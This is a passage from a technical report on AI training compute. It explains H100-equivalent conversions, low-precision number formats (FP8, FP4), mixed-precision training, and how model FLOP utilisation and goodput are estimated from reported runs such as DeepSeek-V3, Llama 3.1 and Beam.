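The evidence for the other makers is more indirect. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Amazon had probably deployed two to three million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. It describes Trainium3 shortly after its launch, when it was unclear whether volume shipments had begun. AMD has announced the MI455X, which succeeds the MI355X and has a memory bandwidth of 23.3 TB/s. AMD measured the new chip's inference speed in its own laboratory in October 2026, according to PCQuest's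 *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs*. The test confirms that AMD has working chips but is weak evidence about sales.

### H100-equivalents

These chips differ so much that a count of them is hard to interpret, so analysts convert it to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak throughput. The conversion depends on the number format used to measure throughput. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, a database of estimated sales, divides each chip's peak dense rate for 8-bit operations, either FP8 or INT8 (8-bit whole numbers), by the H100's rate.

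By this rule, a GB300 GPU counts as 5,000 ÷ 1,979, or about 2.5 H100-equivalents, and a Trainium2 as about 0.66. Hardwareluxx reports that SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre runs 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s. Those 550,000 chips are equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s.

In 16-bit terms the total for Colossus 2 would be the same, because the GB200 and GB300, like the H100, run twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16. Trainium3 runs nearly four times as fast in FP8, so its count depends heavily on the format:

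| Format | Trainium3 | H100 | H100-equivalents per Trainium3 | 100,000 Trainium3 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 671 | 989 | 0.68 | 68,000 |
| FP8 | 2,517 | 1,979 | 1.27 | 127,000 |

A training budget is better calculated from the list of chips, using each one's peak in the format of the run, than from a total in H100-equivalents. Multiplying 127,000 H100-equivalents by the H100's BF16 peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, for example, gives almost twice the actual BF16 peak of these Trainium3 chips. By the ratings above, Rubin counts as about 4 H100s in BF16 and nearly 9 in FP8, so the choice of format will matter more as Rubin spreads.

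Some conversions to H100-equivalents also rest on an assumption about the chip. Huawei's 910C, a Chinese AI chip, has a 16-bit rating of about 800 teraFLOP/s but no published 8-bit rating. You et al. assume that its 8-bit rate is twice as high, making it equivalent to about 0.8 H100s. If it were no faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit arithmetic, it would count as 0.4. They estimate that Huawei produced 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, of which 460,000 were 910Cs. Without the doubling, the total would fall to about 300,000.

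Another way to compare chips is to multiply each chip's throughput by the number of bits in the format, as Epoch AI does in its work on price-performance. The H100 scores about 15,800 from either BF16 (989 × 16) or FP8 (1,979 × 8). This method makes it possible to compare chips with different best formats, but the choice of format can still change a chip's score, as with Trainium3, which scores 10,700 from BF16 and 20,100 from FP8.

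### What the unit misses in inference

An H100-equivalent measures only peak arithmetic throughput. NVIDIA's H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Its peak throughput is the same, so it counts as exactly one H100-equivalent, although the extra memory helps a great deal with some work. AMD says its MI450X and MI455X have the same computing capabilities as each other but 288 and 432 gigabytes of memory, respectively.

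Memory matters especially when a model writes text, though serving many users at once lets them share each read of the parameters. Siavashi and colleagues found that the tensor cores are also underused. The H100 processes BF16 matrices in blocks of 64 rows, and each user's next token fills one row. With one to eight users, only 1.6% to 12.5% of each block does useful work, so a chip with more tensor-core throughput may write text hardly any faster.

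In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an alternative measure for Epoch AI, the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once in agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task in many steps and uses tools such as web search. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, the index assumes a context of 262,000 tokens, which the chip has already processed and whose intermediate results it keeps in memory. Each request then adds only about 1,000 new tokens, so the chip does little new arithmetic compared with the amount of stored data it has to hold and read.

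In November 2026, Epoch AI applied the index to all the AI chips sold so far. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the chips' combined capacity for agentic inference grew by a factor of 4.6 between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while their peak 8-bit throughput grew by a factor of 2.6. Inference capacity per H100-equivalent therefore rose by about 77%. iXBT gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth in inference capacity.

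Most of the difference comes from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300. By mid-2026 these chips supplied about 73% of the estimated inference capacity but only 50% of the peak throughput. On the index, a GB300 counts as eight H200s, although its 8-bit peak is only about 2.5 times that of one H200.

The index estimates what the hardware could do and doesn't account for how mature the software is. When Epoch AI checked the index against the model Kimi K3, the GB300's actual throughput was about half the estimate. The result also depends on the workload, since short conversations with little stored context would put less strain on memory. The 4.6 figure is therefore less certain than the direction of the finding.

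A count of H100-equivalents could also err in the other direction, overstating the growth in inference capacity as Rubin replaces Blackwell. Epoch AI estimates that Rubin will have about 2.2 times the inference capacity of the GB300, but its FP8 rating in the table above is 3.5 times as high.

For pretraining, peak throughput in the right number format remains the better starting point. Reinforcement learning falls between pretraining and inference, because part of it, generating the attempts, is inference. Two clusters with the same number of H100-equivalents may take quite different times to generate the same attempts.

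## Choosing the number format

Formats with fewer bits raise a chip's peak throughput, but real training runs speed up by much less than the peak rises. The lower precision can also make the model slightly worse.

### Range and precision

A floating-point number is a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits set a power of two, and the fraction bits specify a point between that power and the next. For example, 6 is 1.5 × 2². Extra exponent bits widen the range of sizes a format covers, and each extra fraction bit halves the gap between neighbouring numbers.

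| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Largest value | Nearest number to 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 3.4e38 | 3.3, to about seven digits |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 3.4e38 | 3.297 |
| FP8, E4M3 version | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 3.25 |
| FP8, E5M2 version | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 3.5 |
| FP4 | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 3 |

BF16 has the same range as FP32 but much less precision. FP8 has two versions, named for their numbers of exponent and fraction bits. NVIDIA recommends E4M3 where precision matters more and E5M2 where range matters more. FP4 has only seven positive values: 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

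Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the H100's peak throughput because its tensor cores take in about the same number of bits per clock cycle in either format, and so twice as many 8-bit numbers. Multipliers for short fractions also need little space on the chip. Each 8-bit number takes half as much memory as a 16-bit one. The gain from a shorter format depends on the chip's circuits. The H100 has none for FP4, so storing numbers in FP4 doesn't speed up its arithmetic, while the GB300 runs three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8.

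### How mixed-precision training works

What developers call FP8 or FP4 training is really mixed-precision training. The large matrix products run in the low format, and most other steps stay in a higher one. For a typical layer, the work goes like this:

1. The optimiser, the software that updates the parameters, keeps a master copy of them in FP32.
2. Before the forward product, the chip converts the parameters and the layer's inputs to the low format, a step called quantisation.
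3. The tensor cores multiply the low-format numbers but add up the results at higher precision, and write the output in BF16 or FP32.
4. In the backward pass, the chip does the same for the two products that give the gradients.
5. The optimiser applies the gradients to the FP32 master copy.

The FP32 master copy matters because single updates are tiny. A BF16 parameter just above 1 can move only in steps of about 0.008, so rounding would erase an update of 0.001 every time. In FP32, a thousand such updates add up to a change of about 1.

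During quantisation, a number too large for the format overflows, and one so small that it rounds to zero underflows. To avoid both, the software divides each block of numbers by a scaling factor that brings the largest one to the top of the format's range, then multiplies the factor back in after the matrix product.

If a block contains 0.009, 0.0045, 0.0012 and 0.0003, all four values would round to zero in FP4 without scaling. Dividing them by 0.0015 gives 6, 3, 0.8 and 0.2, which round to 6, 3, 1 and 0. After rescaling, the first two are exact, the third is 25% too high and the fourth is zero. But if the block also contained an outlier of 0.09, the scale factor would have to be 0.015, and the original four values would become 0.0075, 0.0075, 0 and 0.

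Smaller blocks limit the damage from an outlier. MXFP4, an open standard, has one scaling factor for every 32 values, and the factor must be a power of two. NVFP4, NVIDIA's own format, has one for every 16 values and stores it in FP8, which allows a closer fit. NVFP4 also has an FP32 factor for the whole matrix. Its block factors raise storage from 4 to 4.5 bits per number.

### DeepSeek-V3 in FP8

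The Chinese developer DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 and published the method in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) write in a follow-up paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, that no large open model had been trained in FP8 before. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, made to comply with export rules.

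DeepSeek ran all three matrix products of the linear layers in FP8, but kept the embeddings, the output layer, the routing of tokens to experts, normalisation, and the attention step's comparisons between tokens in BF16 or FP32. Each group of 128 values passing between layers shared one scaling factor, as did each 128-by-128 block of parameters. With groups this small, E4M3 had enough range even for the gradients, for which earlier work had used E5M2.

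The H800 caused a further problem because its tensor cores keep only about 14 bits when they add up FP8 products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the partial sums to the vector units after every 128 products and added them there in FP32. According to Zhao and colleagues, these transfers are one of the things that reduce FP8's efficiency on the chip.

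To measure how FP8 affects quality, DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both FP8 and BF16, one with 16 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and one with 230 billion on about 0.9 trillion. For both models, the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, which DeepSeek considers within the normal randomness of training. There is no BF16 version of DeepSeek-V3 itself for the same comparison. The result depended on the details of the method. When DeepSeek also scaled the gradients in 128-by-128 blocks, the 16-billion-parameter model diverged, meaning that training broke down.

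The report gives all the inputs for calculating utilisation. Pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million H800 chip-hours, out of 2.788 million for the model's full training.

6 × 37e9 × 14.8e12 ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP

3.3e24 FLOP ÷ (2.664e6 × 3,600 s) ≈ 343e12 FLOP/s per chip

The H800 has the same BF16 peak as the H100, 989 teraFLOP/s, so the utilisation was about 35%. Measured against the FP8 peak of 1,979 teraFLOP/s, the same work on the same chips had a utilisation of 17%.

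Zhao and colleagues report higher figures, measured against the BF16 peak. The difference comes from the attention term, which raises the count from 222 billion to about 250 billion FLOP per token if the software skips masked positions, and higher still if it includes them.

| Operations counted | TeraFLOP/s per chip | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6ND only | 343 | 34.6% | 17.3% |
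| With attention, masked positions skipped | 385 | 38.9% | 19.5% |
| With attention over the full context | 432 | 43.7% | 21.8% |

The published total of 2,664,000 chip-hours may be slightly too low. It is exactly 14.8 trillion tokens multiplied by DeepSeek's stated rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion, so it seems to have been calculated rather than metered and could leave out interruptions. If it does, the average utilisation over the whole period was lower than any of these figures.

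Measured against the BF16 peak, DeepSeek's utilisation is similar to the 38–43% cited earlier for Llama 3.1, even though FP8 had doubled the available peak. FP8 may still have helped, because DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model running over slow links and might have been much slower in BF16. DeepSeek published no BF16 speed for it, so outsiders can't calculate the gain.

### Training in four bits

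NVIDIA reported the first multi-trillion-token run in FP4 in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). It trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an FP8 version. Simply switching every linear layer to FP4 made training diverge, so the method relies on four safeguards:

- About 16% of the linear layers, mostly at the end of the network, stay in BF16.
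- Parameters share scaling factors in 16-by-16 squares. The forward and backward passes read the matrix in different directions, and with square blocks they both get the same rounded values.
- Gradients go through stochastic rounding. A value of 2.3 becomes 3 with a probability of 30% and 2 otherwise, so the errors average out.
- A Hadamard transform, which replaces a group of numbers with sums and differences of them, spreads out the outliers. It turns 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4. Applying it to both matrices in a product leaves the exact answer unchanged.

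The FP4 loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 loss for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. Removing any one of the safeguards made the loss worse.

NVIDIA has since used the method for models it released. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, trained on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, training the larger model took 6.6e24 FLOP, twice as much as DeepSeek-V3. NVIDIA believes this is the largest demonstration of stable NVFP4 training so far.

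Training a second model that size entirely in BF16 for comparison would have been very expensive, so NVIDIA took the partly trained FP4 model at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched everything to BF16 and continued for 74 billion tokens. The FP4 run's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of these BF16 branches. The full effect of FP4 may be larger, because a branch may not recover everything that the earlier FP4 training lost. At the end of the third branch the gap was only 0.03%, but both versions were diverging by then, so the small gap isn't evidence that FP4 did no harm. Switching to BF16 didn't stop the divergence, which suggests that FP4 hadn't caused it.

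### Theoretical and measured speed

In FP4, a GB200 has four times its BF16 peak and a GB300 six times. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter study deals with accuracy and leaves running speed aside. Hu measured both on GB200s in the comparison mentioned earlier, with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens:

| Recipe | Tokens per second per chip | Speed-up over BF16 | Final training loss above BF16 | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP4 peak |
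|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,812 | – | – | 43.6% | – |
| NVFP4, NVIDIA's software | 27,622 | 1.47 | 1.34% | 64.0% | 16.0% |
| The same, last 4 of 32 blocks in BF16 | 27,078 | 1.44 | 0.87% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| MXFP4, Hu's software, Hadamard transform | 37,247 | 1.98 | 2.11% | 86.3% | 21.6% |
| MXFP4, Hu's software, no transform | 37,877 | 2.01 | 6.53% | 87.7% | 21.9% |

The theoretical speed-up of 4 fell to 1.5 with standard software and 2 at best. FP4 speeds up only the matrix products. If these take 60% of the time in BF16 and become four times as fast, the step still needs 0.40 + 0.60 ÷ 4 = 55% of its former time, a speed-up of 1.8. Quantisation also adds work, because the chip must find the largest value in each block, round the numbers and store them in the layouts that the different products need. Hu's "format-aware fusion" does this while the numbers are still on the chip from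 the previous calculation, which reduces transfers to and from main memory. His fastest recipes also used different batch settings from the BF16 run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number format.

Other measurements fall in the same range. *Quartet II* (2026) reports speed-ups on the B200 of 1.48 times for a model with 3.3 billion parameters and 1.68 times for one with 11 billion. Matrix products take up a larger share of the running time in larger models, so a frontier model might gain somewhat more, before accounting for communication between thousands of chips.

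Keeping some layers in BF16 limits the possible speed-up. If 15% of the arithmetic stays in BF16 and the rest runs four times as fast, the maximum speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 4) ≈ 2.8. On a GB300, where the rest runs six times as fast, the maximum is 3.4. The safeguards also reduce measured throughput. In *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026), removing the Hadamard transform and moving the last 16 BF16 layers to FP4 raised the throughput of an 8-billion-parameter model by 21%. That test timed only the forward and backward passes on a single GB200. In Hu's table, keeping four blocks in BF16 reduces speed by only 2%, so the transform may account for much of the 21%.

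### What lower precision costs in quality

Even a 1% gap in loss matters, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In the fits by Kaplan and colleagues, loss is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so making up a 1% gap takes about 22% more compute. After adjusting for loss in this way, the advantage of Hu's NVFP4 run with NVIDIA's software would fall from 1.47 to only 1.1, and that of the MXFP4 recipe with the transform would fall from 1.98 to 1.3. The MXFP4 recipe without the transform would be worse than BF16, despite having the highest throughput.

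This conversion is crude because the exponent comes from small models trained before 2020, and the penalty is higher if part of the loss can never be removed, as Hoffmann and colleagues assume in their equation. Hu also trained each recipe only once and compared single final readings, so 1.1 and 1.3 may not differ. Still, a planner who looks only at throughput would choose the worst recipe in the table.

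During the training of Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA noticed a growing number of gradients that were exactly zero, which reached 7% of all parameters by the end. It then trained a smaller model in both NVFP4 and BF16 on 1 trillion tokens and found about three times as many zero gradients with NVFP4. Many of the corresponding BF16 gradients were below 1e-12, so FP4 had probably rounded small nonzero values to zero. When NVIDIA switched a partly trained model back to BF16, the number of zero gradients returned to normal.

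The main defence of FP4 is that it hardly changes benchmark scores. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model trained in FP4 scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against 62.62% for the FP8 version. The FP4 model did better in mathematics but worse in coding, where it scored 56.7% against 59.5%. NVIDIA suspects the coding gap is partly noise. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) reports a similar result for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 64 billion tokens, which also used FP4 in the attention step and the optimiser. Its loss was 0.84% higher than with BF16, and its average accuracy was 0.1 percentage points lower.

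These comparisons can't rule out a real drop in quality, because benchmarks are noisier than loss. For example, Hu's MXFP4 model with the transform had a 2.1% higher training loss than BF16, but it had a slightly lower loss on separate validation text and beat BF16 on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, MMLU, it scored 25.5% and BF16 scored 28.6%, where guessing gives 25%. Models this small and briefly trained reveal little about the abilities frontier developers care about.

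NVIDIA also found that switching from NVFP4 to BF16 for the last part of training, when the learning rate falls, closes much of the gap, so a developer could keep most of NVFP4's speed. The gap may also shrink as models get larger, since it was smaller for Nemotron 3 Ultra than for NVIDIA's smaller models. But the test on Ultra used branches of the training run instead of a full comparison, and the evidence at this scale comes from NVIDIA, which sells the chips.

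With a careful method, training in FP8 seems to reduce model quality very little. The loss from FP4 still varies widely, and depends on the training recipe as much as on the format.

### Which peak to use in a budget

Utilisation is a fraction of peak throughput, so the utilisation and the peak have to be for the same number format. For DeepSeek-V3, multiplying the FP8 peak of 1,979 teraFLOP/s by 17.3% or the BF16 peak of 989 teraFLOP/s by 34.6% gives the actual throughput of about 343 teraFLOP/s. Multiplying the FP8 peak by 34.6% would double the estimate of training compute to 6.6e24 FLOP.

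With FP4 the error is larger. Suppose a developer plans to run 1,000 GB200s for 30 days and knows that its BF16 runs reach 43.6%, as Hu's did:

| Method | Training compute |
|---|---|
| BF16 throughout | 2.8e24 FLOP |
| NVFP4 at the measured speed of NVIDIA's software | 4.1e24 FLOP |
| MXFP4 at the measured speed of Hu's software, with the transform | 5.6e24 FLOP |
| FP4 peak multiplied by the BF16 utilisation | 1.1e25 FLOP |

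The last line is two to nearly three times too high. Anyone moving to a lower-precision format should measure the new speed in a short trial, or at least use a measured speed-up from a similar model, rather than reuse the old percentage.

Measuring utilisation against the BF16 peak is often more convenient, because it allows comparisons between runs in different formats and works for runs that mix them. Hu makes this choice clear by calling his figures "BF16 MFU". Such a figure can exceed 100%, because it measures the speed of training rather than how busy the circuits are. For example, a GB300 running at 20% of its FP4 peak does 3,000 teraFLOP/s, which is 120% of its BF16 peak.

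To measure how much of the hardware's capacity goes to waste, it is better to use the peak throughput of the format the run actually used. A strict calculation treats the work in each format separately. In DeepSeek-V3's training, each token took roughly 222 billion FLOP in FP8 and 28 billion in BF16, the latter for attention comparisons. At peak speed, these would have taken 0.11 and 0.03 milliseconds of one chip's time. Together they actually took 0.65 milliseconds, so the run used about 22% of what the hardware could have done with that mix of formats.

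## Estimating how much of the peak a run achieves

Large training runs usually achieve less than half of their chips' peak throughput, and some achieve less than a fifth. Chip specifications don't list this share, because it depends on the model, the software, the network and how often the hardware breaks down. A forecaster has to estimate it from reported runs and an understanding of what keeps chips below their peak.

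### Three meanings of utilisation

The developers of PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that Google announced in 2022, proposed the measure that most of the field now uses, model FLOP utilisation or MFU. They compared the number of tokens a system processes per second with the number it could process if every chip ran at its peak and did only the arithmetic the model needs. As a formula:

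**MFU = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ (number of chips × peak throughput)**

Suppose 1,000 H100s train the dense 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples at 940,000 tokens per second. Each token takes 4.2e11 FLOP by the 6ND rule, so the useful rate is 3.9e17 FLOP/s. The chips' combined BF16 peak is 9.9e17 FLOP/s, which gives an MFU of 40%.

Hardware FLOP utilisation, or HFU, also counts recomputed operations, which MFU leaves out. If the chips in the example recomputed the whole forward pass, an MFU of 40% would mean an HFU of 40% × 8/6, or about 53%. For PaLM, Google reported an MFU of 46.2% and an HFU of 57.8%. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) uses the same two definitions and describes how to narrow the gap between them by recomputing only part of the attention step. By its formula, this adds less than 3% to the operations for a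 model with a width of 12,288 and a context of 2,048 tokens.

Two MFU figures can also differ because of the attention term, as DeepSeek-V3's did. In his comparison of number formats, Hu added the full term to the 6ND count. Attention makes up 22% of the total for his 8-billion-parameter model with a context of 8,192 tokens, so the 43.6% he reports for BF16 would be 34% by 6ND alone. Reflection, which developed the mixture-of-experts model Beam, left attention out. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, this omitted only about 2% of the operations in pretraining, because tokens attended only within their own document.

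Monitoring programs such as nvidia-smi display a third figure, "GPU utilisation", which is usually the share of time the chip was running any program, even one that was mostly waiting for data. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, compared it with MFU in almost 3,000 training runs on single GPUs. When the NVIDIA cards processed one text at a time, GPU utilisation was 40–55%, while MFU was about 1%. With 128 texts at a time, MFU reached 28–44% across the six GPUs tested, but GPU utilisation on the NVIDIA cards had levelled off near 90% well before that. On an AMD card, GPU utilisation was 100% throughout.

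Electricity use is also a poor guide to how much of the peak a GPU achieves when that share is low. The GPUs still drew about 60% as much power when processing one text at a time as when processing 128 at once.

More detailed chip readings can also mislead. Siavashi and colleagues describe a case in which an H100's multiprocessors appeared 72% busy while a model generated text for 32 users, but only half of each block of numbers in the tensor cores held real data.

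Other monitoring metrics track MFU much better. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) tested one called OFU over 711 hours of a pretraining run on 6,144 GPUs. On average, OFU was within one percentage point of the MFU calculated from the training software's throughput, whether the run used several number formats or only BF16.

### Losses on a single chip

An H100 can perform 989e12 FLOP/s, but its main memory can deliver only 3.35e12 bytes per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 295 FLOP per byte. A calculation that does less arithmetic than this for each byte it moves leaves the tensor cores waiting for memory.

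Adding two long lists of BF16 numbers falls far below the threshold. Each addition reads two numbers and writes one, so it moves six bytes for a single FLOP. At that ratio, memory bandwidth limits the H100 to about 0.06% of its peak.

Matrix multiplication performs more FLOP per byte as the matrices grow. Multiplying two square BF16 matrices with n rows takes 2n³ FLOP and moves three matrices of 2n² bytes each, provided the chip reads each input only once. The ratio is therefore n/3 FLOP per byte, which passes 295 when n is about 890. In a language model, one of the matrices holds parameters and the other has one row per token. If the parameter matrix is 8,192 by 8,192, about 320 tokens are enough to reach 295 FLOP per byte.

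A chip normally processes thousands of tokens at a time in training, so the large matrix products pass the threshold easily. Normalisation, additions between layers and the optimiser's updates fall below it. These steps contain few operations, but they took much of the running time in the BERT profile described earlier. Software can reduce that time by fusing several steps into one, which keeps the intermediate numbers on the chip.

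Very small models lose time in other ways. Rotaru (2026), in *Neurograf v1*, trained five Romanian language models on the same four H100s:

| Parameters | Tokens per second | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 664,000 | 12% |
| 560 million | 589,000 | 48% |
| 1.5 billion | 224,000 | 51% |
| 3.2 billion | 105,000 | 52% |
| 6 billion | 45,000 | 42% |

The smallest model processed the most tokens but had the lowest GPU utilisation. Rotaru attributes the low utilisation to fixed overheads, such as launching each calculation and synchronising the GPUs, which take up a larger share of a step when it contains little arithmetic. He suggests that memory and communication slowed the largest model, but he didn't profile the runs to confirm either explanation.

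The GPU's power limit also reduces throughput. Large matrix products can push the H100 to its 700-watt limit, and its clock then drops below the 1.83 GHz used to calculate the rated peak. Heat has a smaller effect. While training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta saw throughput vary by 1–2% over the day because higher midday temperatures affected the GPUs' clocks.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a best measured rate of 794.5e12 FLOP/s for matrix multiplication on the H100, from an engineering handbook by Stas Bekman. This is 80% of the rated peak. A clock speed of about 1.47 GHz would explain the whole difference, although other overheads probably contribute. A run with an MFU of 40% therefore achieves half the best rate measured for matrix multiplication alone.

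### Losses between chips

Large models don't fit on one chip. Mixed-precision training needs around 16 bytes per parameter for the parameters, their gradients and the optimiser's state, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.1 terabytes, the memory of 14 H100s, before storing any intermediate results. Developers also want to finish training in weeks instead of decades, so they combine several ways of dividing the work among chips, each of which makes chips wait for one another.

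**Data parallelism** gives each group of chips its own share of the text. The groups must combine their gradients before the next update, so the slowest chip delays the rest. Suppose 16,384 H100s train the 70-billion-parameter model on batches of 16 million tokens, with each copy of the model spread over 64 chips. At 400e12 FLOP/s per chip, the arithmetic takes about one second per batch. Each chip holds 2.2 gigabytes of BF16 gradients and sends about twice that amount, which takes 0.09 seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link.

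Software can hide much of this time by sending gradients while the backward pass is still running. But doubling the number of chips without changing the batch size would halve the arithmetic each chip can overlap with the same transfer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the communication overhead of a common form of data parallelism at 10–15% on 64 GPUs.

**Tensor parallelism** splits individual matrices across chips. Each chip computes part of a layer's result, and the chips have to combine these parts several times per layer before continuing. This requires very fast links, so developers usually keep each group of chips within one server or rack. In the racks that Reflection used for Beam, a GPU can exchange data with the other 71 GPUs in its rack about 18 times as fast as with GPUs in another rack.

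**Pipeline parallelism** places successive layers on different chips. The software cuts each batch into micro-batches and passes them down the line, so the last chips are idle at the start of a batch and the first ones at the end. In the simplest schedule:

idle time ÷ working time = (stages − 1) ÷ micro-batches

With 4 stages and 16 micro-batches, the ratio of idle time to computing time is 3/16, so the chips are idle for 16% of the total time. With 16 stages, they would be idle for 48%. Giving each chip several separate groups of layers divides the ratio by the number of groups. Four groups per chip would reduce the idle share for 16 stages to 19%, but the chips would have to communicate more.

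Adding chips at a fixed batch size lowered utilization in the training of Llama 3.1 405B. When Meta moved from 8,192 to 16,384 H100s, it kept the batch at 16 million tokens, so each copy of the model received 16 sequences per batch instead of 32. This left fewer micro-batches to fill the pipeline's 16 stages. Useful throughput fell from 430e12 to 400e12 FLOP/s per chip, and MFU fell from 43% to 41%.

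**Expert parallelism** puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Each mixture-of-experts layer has to send every token to the chips that hold its assigned experts and then return the results. If one expert receives twice as many tokens as the average, its chip takes about twice as long and the others wait. Dividing the tokens among many experts also makes the matrix products smaller.

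Communication can compete with arithmetic even when the two overlap, because the programs that move data also need some of the chip's multiprocessors. Reflection found that its normalisation step occupied so many multiprocessors that communication stalled. Replacing the normalisation step shortened each training step by 10%.

Good settings therefore matter a great deal. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared training frameworks on identical hardware. With the best settings found for each, one framework ran up to three times slower than another. The paper also found that runs with more overlap between communication and computation were sometimes slower, because dividing the work to allow more overlap can also create more data to send. The Hitchhiker's Guide warns that assigning servers at random on a 512-GPU cluster can make training two to three times slower because the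 network becomes congested.

### Losses over weeks

MFU normally covers only the time when training is running. A run of several weeks also loses time to failures, restarts and repeated work.

Most large runs are synchronous, so a single failed GPU can stop thousands of others. Meta logged 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B. Only 47 were planned, and the other 419 occurred about once every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unplanned interruptions, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches or cables 35. Even so, Meta spent more than 90% of the time on useful training and needed significant manual work only three times.

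To limit the work lost to failures, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the optimiser's records. After a failure, the run restarts from the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. If a failure occurs every five hours, saving once an hour wastes half an hour of work per failure on average, or 10% of the run. Saving every ten minutes reduces this to under 2%, but only if saving takes little time. Beam's pretraining checkpoints were 7.7 terabytes each, so Reflection copied them to storage while training continued.

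Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days and measured "goodput", the share of that time spent on training steps that contributed to the final model. It was 77%, so the run lost about 5 days:

- The company used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days.
- The run had 103 recoveries, with a median of 9.7 minutes until the first new training step. If all of them had taken that long, they would account for 0.7 days.
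- The remaining 2.6 days must have come from recoveries much slower than the median and from repeated work.

Training was also slow after each restart. It typically took 34 minutes to return to 90% of normal speed and 50 minutes to reach 95%. In 19 cases the run crashed again before it had fully recovered. This slow training counts as productive time in goodput, but it explains why Beam's MFU averaged 18% when its steady MFU was 21%.

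Combining the two losses gives 18% × 77%, or about 14% of peak over the whole period. As a rough check, Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that pretraining takes 3.3e24 FLOP, or 13% of what 6,144 chips could do in 21.9 days at the peak Reflection assumed. A forecaster who multiplied the full duration by the steady 21% would overstate the training compute by about 60%.

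Goodput can improve during a run. For the last fifth of Beam's pretraining, Reflection relaunched the run with better hardware checks, alert settings and checkpoint timing, and goodput rose from 73% to 92%. Failure rates also differ between clusters. Beam had one recovery about every 29,000 chip-hours, while Llama 3.1 405B had one unexpected interruption about every 51,000, assuming it used all 16,384 chips throughout.

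### Generating text for reinforcement learning

Generating text uses far less of a chip's peak than training on it. To add one token to each of B attempts, the chip reads each 2-byte BF16 parameter once and uses it for 2 FLOP per attempt, which comes to B FLOP per byte. An H100 would need to generate about 295 attempts at once to reach the memory threshold, and with 32 it can't exceed 11% of its peak.

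Mixture-of-experts models need many more attempts processed together. If each token uses 8 of 128 experts, each expert processes only one attempt in 16 on average, so the chips would have to process about 4,700 attempts at once. For every new token, the chips must also read that attempt's stored context, which isn't shared with other attempts. Longer attempts take up more memory, so fewer fit at once.

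Siavashi and colleagues found that, in the dense layers, the H100 NVL's multiprocessors ran at 73–97% of their maximum rate while reading a new prompt, but at only 6.5–12.7% while writing responses for up to eight users. The useful share was even lower because of the mostly empty tensor-core blocks described earlier.

In Beam's reinforcement learning, 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs generated text for every one that updated the model. If a fifth of a cluster trains at an MFU of 15% and the rest generates text at 5%, the cluster averages 7%. Time spent waiting for tools, scoring or the last few long attempts would lower the average further. Training can also be less efficient than in pretraining. Beam's long attempts required full recomputation to save memory, which pretraining had not needed.

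### Reported figures

The table lists the largest runs first. All percentages are shares of the dense BF16 peak.

| Run | Chips | Format | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta (2024) | 8,192–16,384 H100s | BF16 | 38–43% |
| PaLM, Google (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4s | BF16 | 46% |
| Beam, pretraining (2026) | 6,144 GB300s | BF16 | 21% steady, 18% averaged |
| Beam, context of 32,000 tokens | GB300s | BF16 | 13.7% |
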